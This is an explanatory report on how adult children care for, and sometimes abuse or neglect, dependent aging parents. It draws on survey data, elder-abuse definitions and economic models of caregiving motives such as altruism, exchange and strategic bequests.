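# How Adult Children Treat Aging Parents Who Depend on Them

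## When parents come to depend on their children

Late in life, many parents come to need regular help from the children they raised, from a weekly shopping trip to care that fills most of the child's day. In this report, a dependent parent is an older parent who needs regular help with daily tasks, money or decisions. According to *Moving Toward Universalism?*, an article on the future of long-term care in the United States, over 80% of Americans who reach 65 will eventually need long-term care support. Much of that support comes from family. Adult children are the largest group of family carers, and PRB's *Fact Sheet* on family care reports that they made up 40.7% of the unpaid people helping older Americans in 2022. *Who came to the rescue?*, a study of 9,645 people with some difficulty in daily life, found that in Europe, too, children give more unpaid help than anyone else from outside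 the older person's household.

An adult child may decide what a dependent parent eats, how much they spend and whom they see, as the parent once did for the child. Some writers on artificial intelligence cite this reversal of power as a precedent for a stronger party continuing to treat a weaker one well.

### How dependence arrives

Researchers measure the need for help by a person's ability to do two groups of daily living tasks. The basic tasks are washing, dressing, eating, using the toilet, walking, and getting in and out of a bed or chair. The household tasks include shopping, cooking, housework, using the telephone, taking medicines, and managing money. Someone who can no longer shop or clean can get by with a helper who visits a few times a week, but a person who cannot reach the toilet alone needs someone within earshot day and night.

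Household tasks usually become difficult first. According to Eurostat's *Disability statistics* (2022), 44.9% of people aged 65 and over in a 2019 European Union survey had difficulty with heavy housework, 22.6% with shopping and 20.6% with light housework. Fewer had difficulty getting in and out of a bed or chair (17.2%) or bathing or showering (16.5%). Of the basic tasks, feeding oneself caused difficulty least often. Among Austrian respondents, 16.0% had problems with dressing, 9.6% with using the toilet and 6.6% with eating or drinking, according to *Care for deficits in activities of daily living (ADL) and instrumental ADL*.

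Each person answered only once, so these figures suggest an order in which abilities are lost but don't follow anyone through it. The order also isn't strict. Only about 9% of older Europeans had trouble with the telephone or with their medicines, fewer than had trouble bathing. A parent with early dementia may lose track of the bills while still walking and dressing without help, and a stroke can take away many of these abilities within hours.

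The share of older people who need help depends heavily on how researchers define need. *Older Americans 2024* (2024), by the Federal Interagency Forum on Aging-Related Statistics, uses a broad definition. It reports that in 2021, 37% of people aged 65 and over on Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, had difficulty with at least one daily living task or lived in a care facility. Among those aged 85 and over, the share was 65%. A federal health survey from the first half of 2018, reported by McKnight's Senior Living, used a stricter definition and found that 3.7% of people aged 65 to 74 and 19.6% of those aged 85 and over needed help with personal care such as bathing or eating. That survey also left out nursing homes, where need is greatest.

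The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, estimates that 24% of older people across 27 of its members need long-term care (12% have low needs, 8% moderate and 4% severe). Countries differ widely. In 2022, fewer than 13% of older people in Korea, Ireland and Luxembourg reported limits in daily living tasks, while the share was near or above 30% in Japan, Portugal, Lithuania and Spain, according to the OECD's *Self-rated health and disability at age 65 and over*. Need rises steeply in very old age. In Germany, 54.1% of people aged 85 to 89 and 81.6% of those aged 90 and over officially counted as needing care at the end of 2021, according to bpb's *Pflegebedürftige und Pflegequoten nach Altersgruppen 2021* (2024). Five out of six people with that status, at all ages, lived at home, according to the *Pflegekräftevorausberechnung* from Destatis, the German statistical office.

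Many older people who need help do not get it. *Social care for older adults*, from the Health Survey for England, found that 24% of men and 28% of women aged 65 and over needed help with a basic task in 2021. In the 2024 survey, only 13% of people that age had received any in the previous month. The figures are three years apart, but a change in need over that time is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Eurostat similarly found that 46.6% of older Europeans with severe difficulties said they lacked assistance. The shortage affects how much power parents have, because a parent with only one helper cannot turn down someone rough or grasping as easily as a parent with several possible helpers can.

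### What the child gains and what the parent keeps

A child may gain three kinds of power: over the parent's body, over the parent's money and over the parent's decisions.

Whoever lifts, washes and feeds a parent has power over the parent's body. That person decides when the parent eats, how long a wet sheet stays on the bed, and how gently to handle the parent.

An adult child's control over a parent's money often begins with borrowing the bank card to do the shopping. The child then takes over the bills, and may later act under a power of attorney, a document in which the parent authorizes someone else to act for them.

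Power over decisions covers where the parent lives, which treatment the parent has and who may visit. A child's power grows as the parent's mind declines. The Federal Interagency Forum on Aging-Related Statistics reports that 20.7% of women and 17.6% of men aged 85 and over living outside American nursing homes had dementia in 2022. A court can make this power formal through guardianship, but many children never need a court because they already decide a good deal by answering the phone and driving the car.

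Different children may hold these powers. A daughter may bathe her father every morning while her brother, two hundred miles away, controls their father's bank account. Relatives can also use one power to gain another. *The Depths of Elder Abuse* (Nițulescu, Calapod and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical and legal research, describes older people who must sign over property to keep getting help. It also describes relatives who take control of an older person's phone and online accounts, and with them the person's means of calling for help.

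A parent who depends on a child usually keeps some power. A mother who cannot climb the stairs may still own the house her son lives in, and she can change her will. The property is often substantial. The median net worth of American households headed by someone aged 65 or over was $406,750 in 2022. The law generally lets her make her own decisions unless a court has ruled otherwise. She may also have a husband, other children or a doctor who would notice a bruise. Sometimes the child depends on the parent for rent or cash, but this does not always protect the parent. In *Abuse of older people* (2024), the World Health Organization (WHO) lists an abuser's dependence on the victim, often financial, among the factors that make abuse more likely.

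Several of these sources of bargaining power weaken as parents need more help. Nearly two-thirds of Americans aged 65 to 74 are married. Among those aged 85 and over, under a third are married and just over half are widowed. A mother who owns her house and has a husband looking out for her is therefore more typical at 70 than at 90. Across the OECD, about 27% of older people with care needs have low incomes, compared with 16% of those without. The parents who need the most help thus tend to have the least to bargain with.

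It is less certain how much each counterweight protects parents. *Global Review of Elder Mistreatment Research*, which covers 35 studies, cites one study in which living with a spouse was associated with less abuse and another in which not owning one's home was associated with more. It also cites two in which having more children was associated with more abuse. This may be only because each additional child is another person who might do harm, but it is a reason not to assume that siblings keep one another from mistreating a parent. A parent who lives alone has fewer witnesses, yet WHO lists living alone among the things that make abuse less likely, presumably because nobody else is in the home to commit it.

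### What counts as elder abuse

WHO defines elder abuse as "a single or repeated act, or lack of appropriate action" that causes harm or distress to an older person, within a relationship where there is an expectation of trust. The wording goes back to a declaration of 2002, which the Canadian network CNPEA reproduces in *The Toronto Declaration for the Prevention of Elder Abuse*. PAHO's *Elder abuse*, a briefing for health workers in the Americas, divides such abuse into five kinds:

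- Physical abuse is violence that causes pain or injury, such as hitting, shoving or tying someone to a chair without good reason.
- Psychological abuse includes insults, shouting, threats, and cutting a person off from friends.
- Financial abuse is the improper use of an older person's money or property, from small thefts to a forged signature on a deed.
- Sexual abuse covers any sexual act or touching without consent, and also sexual remarks or forced exposure to sexual material.
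- Neglect is a failure, by someone responsible for an older person, to meet basic needs such as food, medicine, hygiene or supervision.

WHO's own list adds abandonment and serious loss of dignity and respect, which most researchers fold into the five.

Every count of abuse depends on how these categories are defined. Definitions differ on whether abuse must be intentional. The Toronto Declaration includes unintentional neglect, so it covers a son whose bedridden mother develops sores because he did not know she had to be turned. The overview page of WHO's *Abuse of older people* refers to an *intentional* act or failure to act, which seems to exclude him. Definitions also differ on severity. Those on the website of NICE, a Canadian network on the care of older people, restrict psychological abuse to severe or persistent behavior. A researcher who follows them will not count one evening of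 shouting, but one who takes WHO's "single act" literally may. Neglect also requires that someone first be responsible for the parent's care, so a daughter who lives abroad and never took on her father's care may not be neglectful in this sense, even if she is cold toward him.

In testimony to Canada's Parliament, published by openparliament.ca, one witness called the phrase about trust the key factor in a much-debated definition of elder abuse, since it excludes every case in which the older person and the offender do not know each other. Talking a widow out of her savings is fraud if a stranger pretending to be her grandson does it, and it is also elder abuse if her real grandson does it. The distinction has a practical basis, because a widow can hang up on a stranger or change the locks, but she cannot so easily shut out the grandson who brings her dinner. If she reports him, she may lose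 both his help and her relationship with him. The definition leaves out a great deal of harm to older people, and it makes abuse look more like a family matter than a definition covering all crime against them would.

### How common abuse is, and who commits it

Prevalence is easy to confuse with the perpetrator share. Prevalence is the share of older people who were abused in a stated period, usually the past year. WHO estimates it at about one in six people aged 60 and over worldwide, counting abuse by anyone but excluding abuse in institutions. The perpetrator share is the share of abuse cases in which a given kind of person, such as an adult child, was the abuser.

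Adult children can be responsible for a large share of abuse cases even when few of them abuse a parent. In a hypothetical town with 10,000 older parents, each with two living children, 500 parents suffer abuse in one year, a prevalence of 5%. An adult child is responsible in 200 of these cases, a spouse in 150, and other relatives, friends and paid carers in the remaining 150. Adult children are the most common abusers, responsible for 40% of cases, but only 2% of the parents suffered abuse by a child. If one child was responsible in each of those cases, 200 of the town's 20,000 children, or 1%, abused a parent.

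Adult protective services (APS) are the US public agencies that investigate reports of abuse of older and disabled adults. Their files include only families that someone has reported. Suppose the town's APS office hears of 50 cases: 30 in which a child did the harm, 10 in which a spouse did, and 10 others. Children did the harm in 60% of these cases. A caseworker who reads only these files could conclude that grown children are a danger to their parents, even though 99% of the town's grown children did no harm.

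The low figure can also mislead, because it is an average over all older people, most of whom still do their own shopping. It is a poor guide to how children treat parents once they have real power over them. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 parents are dependent, and that 120 of the 200 parents abused by a child are among them. The rate of abuse is then 6% for dependent parents and 1% for the rest.

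Researchers draw a population sample at random from all older people, whether or not anyone suspects abuse. A case sample consists of people already known to an agency, hospital or court because someone suspected abuse. Researchers can estimate the prevalence of abuse only from a population sample, but a case sample gives them many serious cases to study in detail, including cases a random survey would almost never reach. Population samples can also be used to estimate what share of perpetrators are adult children. Nițulescu and colleagues report that adult children were the most common offenders in Australia's national prevalence study, but that finding alone doesn't show what share of Australian children ever harm a parent.

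### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers have approached the treatment of dependent parents from many directions, and each has its blind spot.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers can learn from it | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of carers | How much help children give, and which children give it | Children who give none; harm that carers will not admit |
| Economic models and tests | Whether help varies with a likely inheritance or another return | Affection and duty, except by inference |
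| Studies of families over time | What divorce, estrangement or migration does to later help | Families who drop out of the study |
| Surveys of older people | Prevalence, and who did the harm | Parents too ill, afraid or closely watched to answer |
| Clinical studies of dementia | Treatment of parents who cannot speak for themselves | Families who never come to a clinic |
| Comparisons of abusers with other carers | What sets abusers apart | How common abuse is |
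| Court, bank and agency records | How money leaves a parent's hands | Whatever nobody noticed or reported |
| Interviews with parents and children | How a child overrules a parent, and how each explains it | How often it happens |
| Death records and assisted-dying registers | Killings, and the reasons people give for asking to die | Pressure that leaves no record |
| Trials and service evaluations | Whether a program reduces abuse | Families who refuse to take part |

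The same household can look quite different depending on who is interviewed. A daughter may truthfully tell a survey of carers that she spends thirty hours a week looking after her mother, while her mother truthfully tells another interviewer that the daughter has taken her bank card and will not give it back.

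## Surveys of carers: how much adult children do, and which ones do it

*Caregiving in the US 2025* (2025) is a standard American source on carers, produced by the National Alliance for Caregiving, a nonprofit, with AARP, a membership organization for people over 50. Researchers asked whether anyone in the household had given unpaid care in the past 12 months to a relative or friend aged 18 or over. Examples of care included chores, managing money and regular visits, and the carer did not have to live with the person. A son who visits his mother every Sunday and a daughter who lifts her mother out of bed each morning could therefore both answer yes.

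The estimates come from a survey of 6,858 carers from a randomly recruited panel. AARP's *New Report Reveals Crisis Point for America's 63 million Family Caregivers* (2025) puts the number of carers nationwide at 63 million, 59 million of whom looked after an adult. About 40% of them cared for a parent, 15% for a spouse and 11% for a friend, neighbor or other nonrelative. Special Olympics' *Caregiving in the US* (2025), which summarizes the survey, gives the 59 million as 22.5% of American adults. If 40% of them care for a parent, that is about 24 million people, or 9% of adults.

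A separate Pew Research Center survey of 8,750 adults produced a similar figure. Parker (2026), in *Family Caregiving in an Aging America*, reports that 10% of all adults consider themselves a carer for a parent aged 65 or over. The share is 24% among adults who have a parent that old and 31% among those with a parent aged 75 or over.

Pew reported care of parents separately from care of spouses, so its figures show more clearly what children do. Of those caring for a parent, 52% regularly help with errands, housework or repairs, 42% with managing health care and 39% with managing money. Only 16% regularly help with personal care such as bathing or dressing, and another 15% sometimes do. Nearly a third of these self-described carers do none of the four things regularly.

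Surveys that group all carers together suggest heavier work. Rodriguez reports in North Carolina Health News that 65% of carers in the AARP survey help with at least one basic daily task. More than half of all carers do medical or nursing tasks, such as dressing wounds or giving injections, but only 22% have had any training for them.

Hours are harder to assign to children because the figures also include spouses. AARP's companion report on people who care for someone aged 50 or over puts the average at 26 hours a week, up from 22 in 2020. When interviewed, these carers had been providing care for an average of five years, up from 3.9 in 2020. The John A. Hartford Foundation's *NAC and AARP Report* notes that 23% give 40 hours or more a week, which means the other 77% average less than 22. Most spouses live with the person they look after, so the typical son or daughter probably does less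 than 26 hours.

### Putting a price on the work

AARP's *Economic Value of Family Caregiving Reaches $1 Trillion Dollars Annually* (2026) estimates what all this care would cost if someone had to buy it. The calculation multiplies hours by a price:

49.5 billion hours × $20.41 an hour = about $1.01 trillion a year

The published total works out to about 840 hours a year for each of the 59 million carers, or 16 a week. This is well below AARP's average of 27 hours a week for carers of adults, because many people provide care for only part of the year. AARP estimates that about 37 million people provided care in a given month. If 37 million people each gave 27 hours a week all year, they would provide 52 billion hours, close to the published total.

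The $1 trillion estimate of the value of family care depends as much on the hourly price assigned to care as on the number of hours. That price ranges from $14.12 in Louisiana to $27.05 in Washington state. AARP's *Family Caregivers Account for $1 Trillion in Essential Care* says that the national figure rose from $16.59 in the previous edition, and attributes the rise to home care costs and wages. At the old price, the same hours would be worth $821 billion. AARP also changed its methods for the new edition, so comparing the two editions' totals is a poor guide to how much more care families now provide.

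RAND's *Valuing the Care We Provide Our Elders*, an older estimate, put informal care of elderly Americans at 30 billion hours a year. The estimated value of those hours varied widely with the price used, from $221 billion at the minimum wage to $522 billion at the carers' own earnings and $642 billion at the cost of skilled nursing.

AARP values care at the price of hired help, so its estimate leaves out carers' losses, such as a promotion turned down or a back injury. It also leaves out whatever the parent gives in return, such as a free room. The $1 trillion total covers care of all adults, not just parents. One of the two families in AARP's article is a couple in Oregon who look after their disabled grown daughter. Forty percent of the total would be about $400 billion, but that is probably too high for care of parents if spouses put in longer hours than children do.

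### Whether parents who need help get it

Surveys of carers miss children who give no help. Pew surveyed all adults and found that 69% of those with a parent aged 75 or over do not consider themselves carers. But many of those parents need no help, or get it from a spouse or another child. Researchers have to interview older people to find the parents who go without help they need.

Freedman, Margolis and colleagues (2026), in *The Future Availability of Family Caregivers*, used 2022 interviews with 4,547 Americans aged 65 and over, drawn from the Medicare rolls. They counted a person as having an unmet need if, in the past month, a lack of help had led to a problem such as having to stay in bed or going without a wash. They found that 15.1% of older people had an unmet need. The table shows the percentage for each family type, out of all older people in the group, whether or not they needed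 care.

| Older person's family | Needs care, has no family carer | Has an unmet need |
|---|---|---|
| No spouse, no children | 17.3% | 20.2% |
| No spouse, biological children only | 12.8% | 21.5% |
| No spouse, any stepchildren | 14.5% | 19.2% |
| Spouse, no children | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| Spouse, biological children only | 7.6% | 10.2% |
| Spouse, any stepchildren | 10.3% | 13.3% |

"Family carer" here includes friends and other unpaid helpers. Among people without a spouse, those with children were less likely than those without children to be both in need of care and without a family carer, but they were no less likely to have an unmet need. Having a spouse was associated with a much lower rate of unmet need than having children was.

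This is weaker evidence against children than it seems. The survey did not recruit people who were already in nursing homes. If childless people enter nursing homes sooner, those who remain at home are the healthier ones. Married people also tend to be younger. Still, about a third of older Americans who need care suffer some consequence of inadequate help. Many of them have family carers, but a child who visits only on certain days cannot help with needs that arise on other days.

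Estimates of unmet need depend on how it is defined. Freedman and colleagues cite a study of people who had difficulty washing, dressing or getting about, in which 80% received no help but only 29% suffered a bad consequence. Many of the others presumably managed slowly, or with equipment such as a grab rail.

*Unaddressed functional difficulty and care support* (Li, Ha and Hoffman, 2023) used data from the Health and Retirement Study, which has interviewed Americans over 50 every two years. It covered interviews from 2008 to 2018 with people aged 55 and over living outside nursing homes. At least one daily living task was difficult for 21.5% of White, 35.2% of Black and 33.9% of Hispanic respondents. In each group, nearly six in ten of those with a difficulty had at least one for which they had neither help nor suitable equipment. Most of the help people received came from family and friends,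 who gave White people with difficulties 12.3 hours a week, Black people 17.3 and Hispanic people 20.4. Every group received about two hours of paid care a week.

The main source in Europe is SHARE, a survey of people aged 50 and over in many countries, but some studies that use it miss much of what children do. *A dynamic approach to unmet needs in long-term care for older people*, which follows people from 2011 to 2022, defines informal care as personal care from someone in the same household, so it would not count a daughter who lives nearby and comes every morning to wash her father. *Informal and formal long-term care utilization and unmet needs in Europe*, which covers 35,547 people in 18 countries, does count help from outside the home, but it groups children with spouses and friends and excludes help with paperwork.

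*The Translation of Intergenerational Care Potential Into Care Receipt of Older Parents*, which looked only at care from children, found that parents without a partner were about 25 percentage points more likely to receive it than parents with one. Parents who lost a partner during the study were also much more likely to receive it than those whose partner survived. Many children, then, take over when the husband or wife is gone, so the amount of help children give a married parent may be a poor guide to how much they would give later.

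### Daughters, sons and siblings

Women make up about 60% of American carers, a share that has barely changed in ten years. That figure includes wives and friends as well as daughters. *The Power of Daughters* (Frase, Suitor and colleagues, 2022) summarizes earlier research, which found that older mothers receive more care from daughters than from sons, prefer daughters as carers and feel closer to them.

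*The Translation of Intergenerational Care Potential* found that having at least one daughter did not significantly raise a parent's chance of getting care from a child. One explanation it offers is that sons feel more obliged to help when they have no sisters. Frase and colleagues similarly predicted that sons would give their mothers less care the more daughters there were, because mothers would turn to a daughter when they had the choice. If this is right, a daughter with a brother may do most of the work, while in a family of two sons, one of them may do much of what a daughter would have done. The gap between daughters and sons would then affect who does the work more than whether the parent gets help.

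The study may understate the difference between sons and daughters, because it also adjusted for how often each child saw the parent and how much emotional support passed between them. If daughters do more because they keep in closer touch, adjusting for contact would hide part of the difference.

More sons may be providing care even though their share of carers looks flat. The number of American carers rose by 20 million between 2015 and 2025, to 63 million. Men made up about 40% throughout, so the number of male carers would have grown from about 17 million to about 25 million. That count includes husbands, so the growth in caring sons could be smaller or larger than this implies.

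Siblings may often leave the care to one brother or sister. In 2022 about 24 million family carers helped 12 million older Americans, an average of two carers per person, yet only 53% of the carers in the National Alliance for Caregiving's survey had unpaid help from anyone else. Older people with more close relatives don't reliably have fewer unmet needs, either. Freedman and colleagues found unmet needs among 12.7% of older people with three close relatives, counting a spouse, children and stepchildren, and among 14.9% of those with four or more. Their count doesn't separate out only children, because a person's one close relative may be a spouse rather than a child.

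Children who live close by help more. *Time Help From Adult Children During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Lin, Wiemers and colleagues, 2023) found that older Americans with a child nearby were much more likely to get help with shopping, errands, rides or chores. But some children move closer because a parent needs help. Lori Carter, one of the carers in AARP's article, moved from California back to her childhood home in Arizona to look after her 93-year-old mother. A survey taken after the move would record a daughter who lives close and helps, even though she lives close because her mother needed help.

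### What caring costs the child

Carers of parents are more likely to report harm than benefit in most parts of their lives. In Pew's survey, 39% of those who regularly helped a parent said it had hurt their emotional well-being, and 28% said it had improved it. For physical health the figures were 33% and 19%, and for finances 32% and 18%. Women were more likely than men to report emotional harm (47% compared with 30%).

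These are people's own judgments of cause, and a daughter whose father has had a stroke might be unhappier even if a nurse did all the work. *Frail parents and adult children's life-satisfaction*, a Norwegian study of about 3,100 adults, separated the effect of giving care from the effect of having a parent who needs it. It compared the same people at different interviews, so that lasting differences between carers and others could not distort the result. Daughters became less satisfied with life when a parent came to need care, while sons showed no measurable change. Giving the care themselves did not seem to lower daughters' satisfaction any further, but this estimate is about twice as uncertain as the one for having a parent in need, so caring may still do some extra harm. Even so, part of the harm that surveys attribute to caring probably comes from having a parent in decline.

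The same problem affects claims about earnings. Among working carers of all kinds, 58% go in late, leave early or take time off to give care. In Pew's survey, 39% of lower-income adults with an aging parent or partner were carers, compared with 16% of upper-income adults. Caring may have lowered some carers' incomes, but people with little money also cannot pay someone else to provide care. A sound estimate of lost wages would have to compare carers with similar workers whose parents stayed well.

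Pew's carers were much more positive about their relationship with the parent. Helping had improved it for 56% and harmed it for 16%, by their own account, and men and women were about equally positive. A parent who resents being hurried through a bath might answer differently. The hours spent on care don't show how well the parent is treated, because rough care can take as long as gentle care.

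## Economic models and tests: why children help

A daughter may look after her mother out of love or in the hope of inheriting the house, and a survey of the hours she spends would not show which. Economists try to separate these motives because they lead to different treatment when circumstances change. If the parent's money runs out, a child who helps out of concern would be expected to continue, while one who helps in return for payment would be expected to stop.

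### Four models

Each of the models below can be reduced to a child who weighs the trouble of one more hour of help against what that hour brings. Let h be the child's weekly hours of help. Each further hour costs more than the last, because it cuts deeper into work, sleep or the child's own family. If the h-th hour costs c × h dollars' worth of trouble, and each hour brings a reward R, the child stops where the two are equal:

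c × h = R, so h = R ÷ c

The models differ in what R is. The published versions are much richer, but these simple forms are enough to show where their predictions differ.

The altruism model usually starts from Gary Becker's *A Theory of Social Interactions* (1974). The child's welfare includes the parent's:

child's total welfare = child's own comfort + a × parent's welfare

Here a is 0 for an indifferent child and 1 for a child who cares about the parent as much as about themselves. If an hour of help is worth N dollars to the parent, then R = a × N. Help rises with need, and the parent's money matters only because a richer parent can hire someone and so needs the child less.

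In the exchange model, which Donald Cox developed in *Motives for Private Income Transfers* (1987), the parent pays for help with gifts, a free room or babysitting. If the price is p dollars an hour, R = p. A parent will not pay more than the help is worth and cannot pay more than they have. Under this model, a parent may have to give more to a child who earns well, because that child's time is worth more, whereas an altruistic parent would give that child less.

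In *The Strategic Bequest Motive*, Bernheim, Shleifer and Summers (1985) proposed that parents hold on to wealth they can leave to others and divide it according to how the heirs behave. In this model, a child's reward for one more hour of help is R = b × W, where W is the wealth the parent can leave and b is the fraction of it that the extra hour earns the child. With only one possible heir, b is zero, because the parent has no one else to leave the money to and the child knows it. Even a large pension adds nothing to W if it ends at death.

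Cox and another economist, Oded Stark, developed the idea of the demonstration effect in *On the Demand for Grandchildren*. A son helps his parents so that his own children see it and later do the same for him. If each hour they see brings him d hours of help in old age, and he values each of those at F dollars, then R = d × F. If he has no children, R is zero. Care becomes a kind of retirement saving, so *Shaping intergenerational relationships* predicts that people will help their parents more when ordinary savings earn little and when they expect to live long. Since women live longer than men, daughters have more to gain.

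### One family under each model

Take an invented family: a widow of 82 with $200,000, a daughter who helps her, a son, and a grandson of 12 who lives with the daughter. The daughter's first weekly hour costs her $2 worth of trouble, her second $4 and her tenth $20, so c is 2. The other numbers make every model start from the same place, a reward of $10 an hour and therefore five hours a week:

- Altruism: an hour of help is worth $20 to the mother, and the daughter gives her mother's welfare half the weight of her own (0.5 × $20).
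- Exchange: the mother pays half of what an hour is worth to her, as long as she has the money.
- Strategic bequest: each hour wins the daughter 0.005% of the estate.
- Demonstration effect: each hour the grandson sees brings half an hour of help later, which the daughter values at $20 an hour.

If the mother loses her savings, she has to let her cleaner go, so an hour of her daughter's help is worth $24 to her rather than $20. If she instead keeps her savings but has a stroke, the value of an hour doubles. The table gives the daughter's weekly hours of help.

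| Situation | Altruism | Exchange | Strategic bequest | Demonstration effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Savings gone | 6 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Stroke, savings intact | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Stroke, savings gone | 12 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Starting point, but no brother | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Starting point, but no grandson | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The stroke alone cannot distinguish altruism from exchange. A sicker mother gets more help from a loving daughter, but also from a daughter she pays, because she is willing to pay more. That children do more for sicker parents is therefore weak evidence of affection. The two models differ most when the mother is both ill and poor, where altruism predicts 12 hours of help and exchange predicts none.

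In the strategic bequest model, the mother's threat works only while she can change her will. If dementia leaves her legally unable to make a new one, the old will stands, and her daughter gains no more inheritance by visiting. A child who already controls the parent's bank account may see no need to earn an inheritance.

### Does a likely inheritance bring more attention?

Bernheim, Shleifer and Summers tested their model on a survey of Americans who were retiring in the 1970s. They measured attention by how often children visited or telephoned. As the model predicts, parents with more wealth to leave received more attention, but only in families with at least two children. They concluded that parents often use bequests to pay for services.

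Perozek (1998), in *A Reexamination of the Strategic Bequest Motive*, repeated the test on another American survey with more detail about the children and the family, and found that the link between wealth and attention was fragile. Wealthy parents differ from poor ones in many ways that could affect how often their children call, including how far away the children live and how well they have done. Telephone calls are also very different from physical care such as washing and lifting.

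Later researchers looked at who inherited. In *Bequests and informal long-term care*, Groneck (2017) used interviews with relatives of Americans who had died. He compared siblings and found that those who had given care were 5.4 percentage points more likely to inherit. Where the parent left an estate, carers received $19,600 more on average than siblings who had not given care. The link appeared only when there was a written will, which suggests that parents chose this deliberately. In an earlier version, *Bequests and Informal Long-Term Care* (2014), Groneck and a co-author argued that the bequests reflected exchange rather than altruism, partly because better-off children were more likely to inherit.

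Hunt (2025), in *Sharing the caring?*, extended the data to 2018 and found nearly the same average, $16,187. But only 54% of the children had a parent who left anything, and a few rich families accounted for much of the difference. The extra amount shrinks quickly as the sample comes closer to ordinary families:

| Children included | Extra inheritance for a child who gave care (2012 dollars) |
|---|---|
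| Only those whose parent left an estate | $16,187 |
| All children | $9,438 |
| All except those with the richest 1% of parents | $7,789 |
| All except those with the richest 5% of parents | $4,050 |
| All except those with the richest 10% of parents | $3,217 |

An adult child who gives care spends an average of 77 hours a month on it, according to a figure Hunt cites. Over two years, the extra inheritance of $3,217 would come to about $1.74 an hour. It would have paid for about three weeks of a full-time home health aide, who cost $4,760 a month in the same dollars.

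These figures make it unlikely that most American children who care for a parent do it for the inheritance. They are weaker evidence about the minority with rich parents. They also record what children received, which may differ from what they hoped for. A son may spend years looking after his father in the hope of inheriting a house that is then sold to pay for a nursing home. Another may expect nothing but inherit a larger share because his father was grateful.

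A far larger Dutch study, *Of Love and Other Motives* (Alessie, Angelini and Suari-Andreu, 2026), used tax and population records on 589,693 inheritances between 2007 and 2021. Siblings received exactly equal amounts in 72% of them. Daughters inherited the same as their brothers, and children who lived in the parent's neighborhood received only about 2.7% more than siblings in another municipality. The pattern was much the same after sudden deaths as after foreseeable ones, so equal shares were probably not just the result of parents dying before they had decided what to leave each child.

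The Dutch records do not show who gave care. Alessie and colleagues inferred it from sex and distance, since survey data show that Dutch daughters and children who live nearby give more. This measure is imprecise. If one in ten of the nearby children gave heavy care and inherited 20% more for it, the average inheritance for all nearby children would rise by just 2%. Dutch parents can also withhold less of an inheritance, because the law guarantees each child half of an equal share, and they have less need to threaten to do so, because public care is generous. In the United States, more than a third of parents with wills plan to divide their estates unequally, according to research that Alessie and colleagues cite.

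Equal division of an estate poses a problem for the strategic bequest model but doesn't refute it, because a parent whose threat to reduce a child's inheritance works never has to carry it out. If both children visit faithfully because each fears losing their share, the mother can divide her estate equally, and the records will show no effect of visits on inheritance.

How siblings respond to one another is perhaps a better test. Children competing for an estate should feel pressure to keep up with a sibling who visits often, while children who mainly want their mother looked after can do less once someone else is helping. Hunt's data fit the second motive better. Among Americans with a sick, single parent and one sibling, sons were less likely to give care if the sibling was a sister, and daughters were more likely to if the sibling was a brother. Parents with two sons received 39 hours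 of family care a month, compared with 54 for those with a son and a daughter and 58 for those with two daughters.

### Payment during the parent's lifetime

A parent can also pay while alive, and European studies of such payments disagree. *Is It True Love?* (Alessie, Angelini and Pasini, 2014) used the European survey SHARE to test whether altruism or exchange better explains the money parents gave to children and the time children gave to parents. For both, it rejected pure altruism in favor of exchange.

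Pure altruism is a strict hypothesis, however, because it rules out any help given in return for something. A daughter who would visit her father anyway, but comes more often because he minds her children, is enough to contradict it. The result shows that exchange plays some part in European families, but not that the visits would end without it.

In the Dutch records, by contrast, children in the wealthiest quarter of the population were about 26% less likely to receive a gift in a given year than their siblings in the poorest quarter, when both parents were alive and living together. Sex and distance made little consistent difference, although children living with their parents received fewer gifts, perhaps because they were getting free housing instead. The altruism model predicts that parents will give more to children who need it, but this pattern is evidence about the parents' motives.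 Even when parents give out of kindness, a child may help in order to keep receiving gifts.

The timing of gifts can also be misleading, because parents who give money away after their health declines may not be paying for care. Suari-Andreu and van Lent (2025) used Dutch hospital admissions to study sudden declines in health, and found that parents became more likely to give money away afterward. Further analysis suggested that the parents were trying to reduce the inheritance tax on their estates.

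### Do children help so that their own children will?

The demonstration effect is difficult to test because people with children differ from people without them. Parents of young children also have a reason to see more of the grandparents, who babysit. In European survey data, women with children live closer to their own parents than childless women do, but the demonstration effect and babysitting explain this equally well.

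Mitrut and Wolff (2009), in *A causal test of the demonstration effect theory*, avoided part of this problem by comparing Romanian parents of young daughters with parents of young sons. A baby's sex is largely chance, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. If parents expect more care in old age from a daughter than from a son, or expect daughters and sons to learn from different examples, then the child's sex should affect how they treat their own parents. They found that the sex of a young child affected contact with the grandparents.

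The design is clever, but it leaves other explanations open. Grandparents may enjoy a granddaughter's company more or less than a grandson's, and a small boy may be harder to take on a long visit. The study also measured contact rather than care, and a family lunch is easier to demonstrate to children than years of nursing. By the time an elderly parent needs daily care, the carer's own children have often grown up and moved out, so they may see little of it. The demonstration effect may help explain visits, but there is little direct evidence that it explains heavy care.

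### Parents who have nothing to give

*Family Support During Hard Times* (Schaller and Eck, 2025) provides the best evidence on poor parents. It compares the same American families before and after a loss of wealth, the end of a job, the death of a spouse or a decline in health.

Parents who lost wealth or earnings sharply cut what they gave their adult children, especially in households that had little wealth to begin with. Schaller and Eck found that children in both rich and poor families gave more care after a wide range of these losses, and children of poorer parents also sent them more money. If children were helping in exchange for payment, they should have given less care after such losses.

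Hunt's results fit with this. Nearly half of the children in his sample had parents who died with nothing to leave, and he found no convincing evidence that carers were commonly repaid through free housing or childcare. Black and Hispanic Americans with difficulties receive more hours of help than White Americans despite having much less wealth on average, which also fits, though their needs may be greater.

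Wealth probably still has some influence. Older Americans who own their home are more likely to get care from a child than those who rent, even after researchers account for other differences between the two groups. A house can be an inheritance, but it can also give a daughter somewhere to stay while she looks after her father. A parent with little money may still have a spare bed or a few hours of babysitting to offer, at least until they become too ill.

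On balance, the evidence suggests that many children help parents who cannot repay them, and that payment leads to some additional help, mostly in families with money. But care can increase on average while many children do nothing, and parents who receive more care than before may still get too little.

### Why the motives are hard to separate

Most children probably have more than one reason to help. The four rewards then add up:

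R = (a × N) + p + (b × W) + (d × F)

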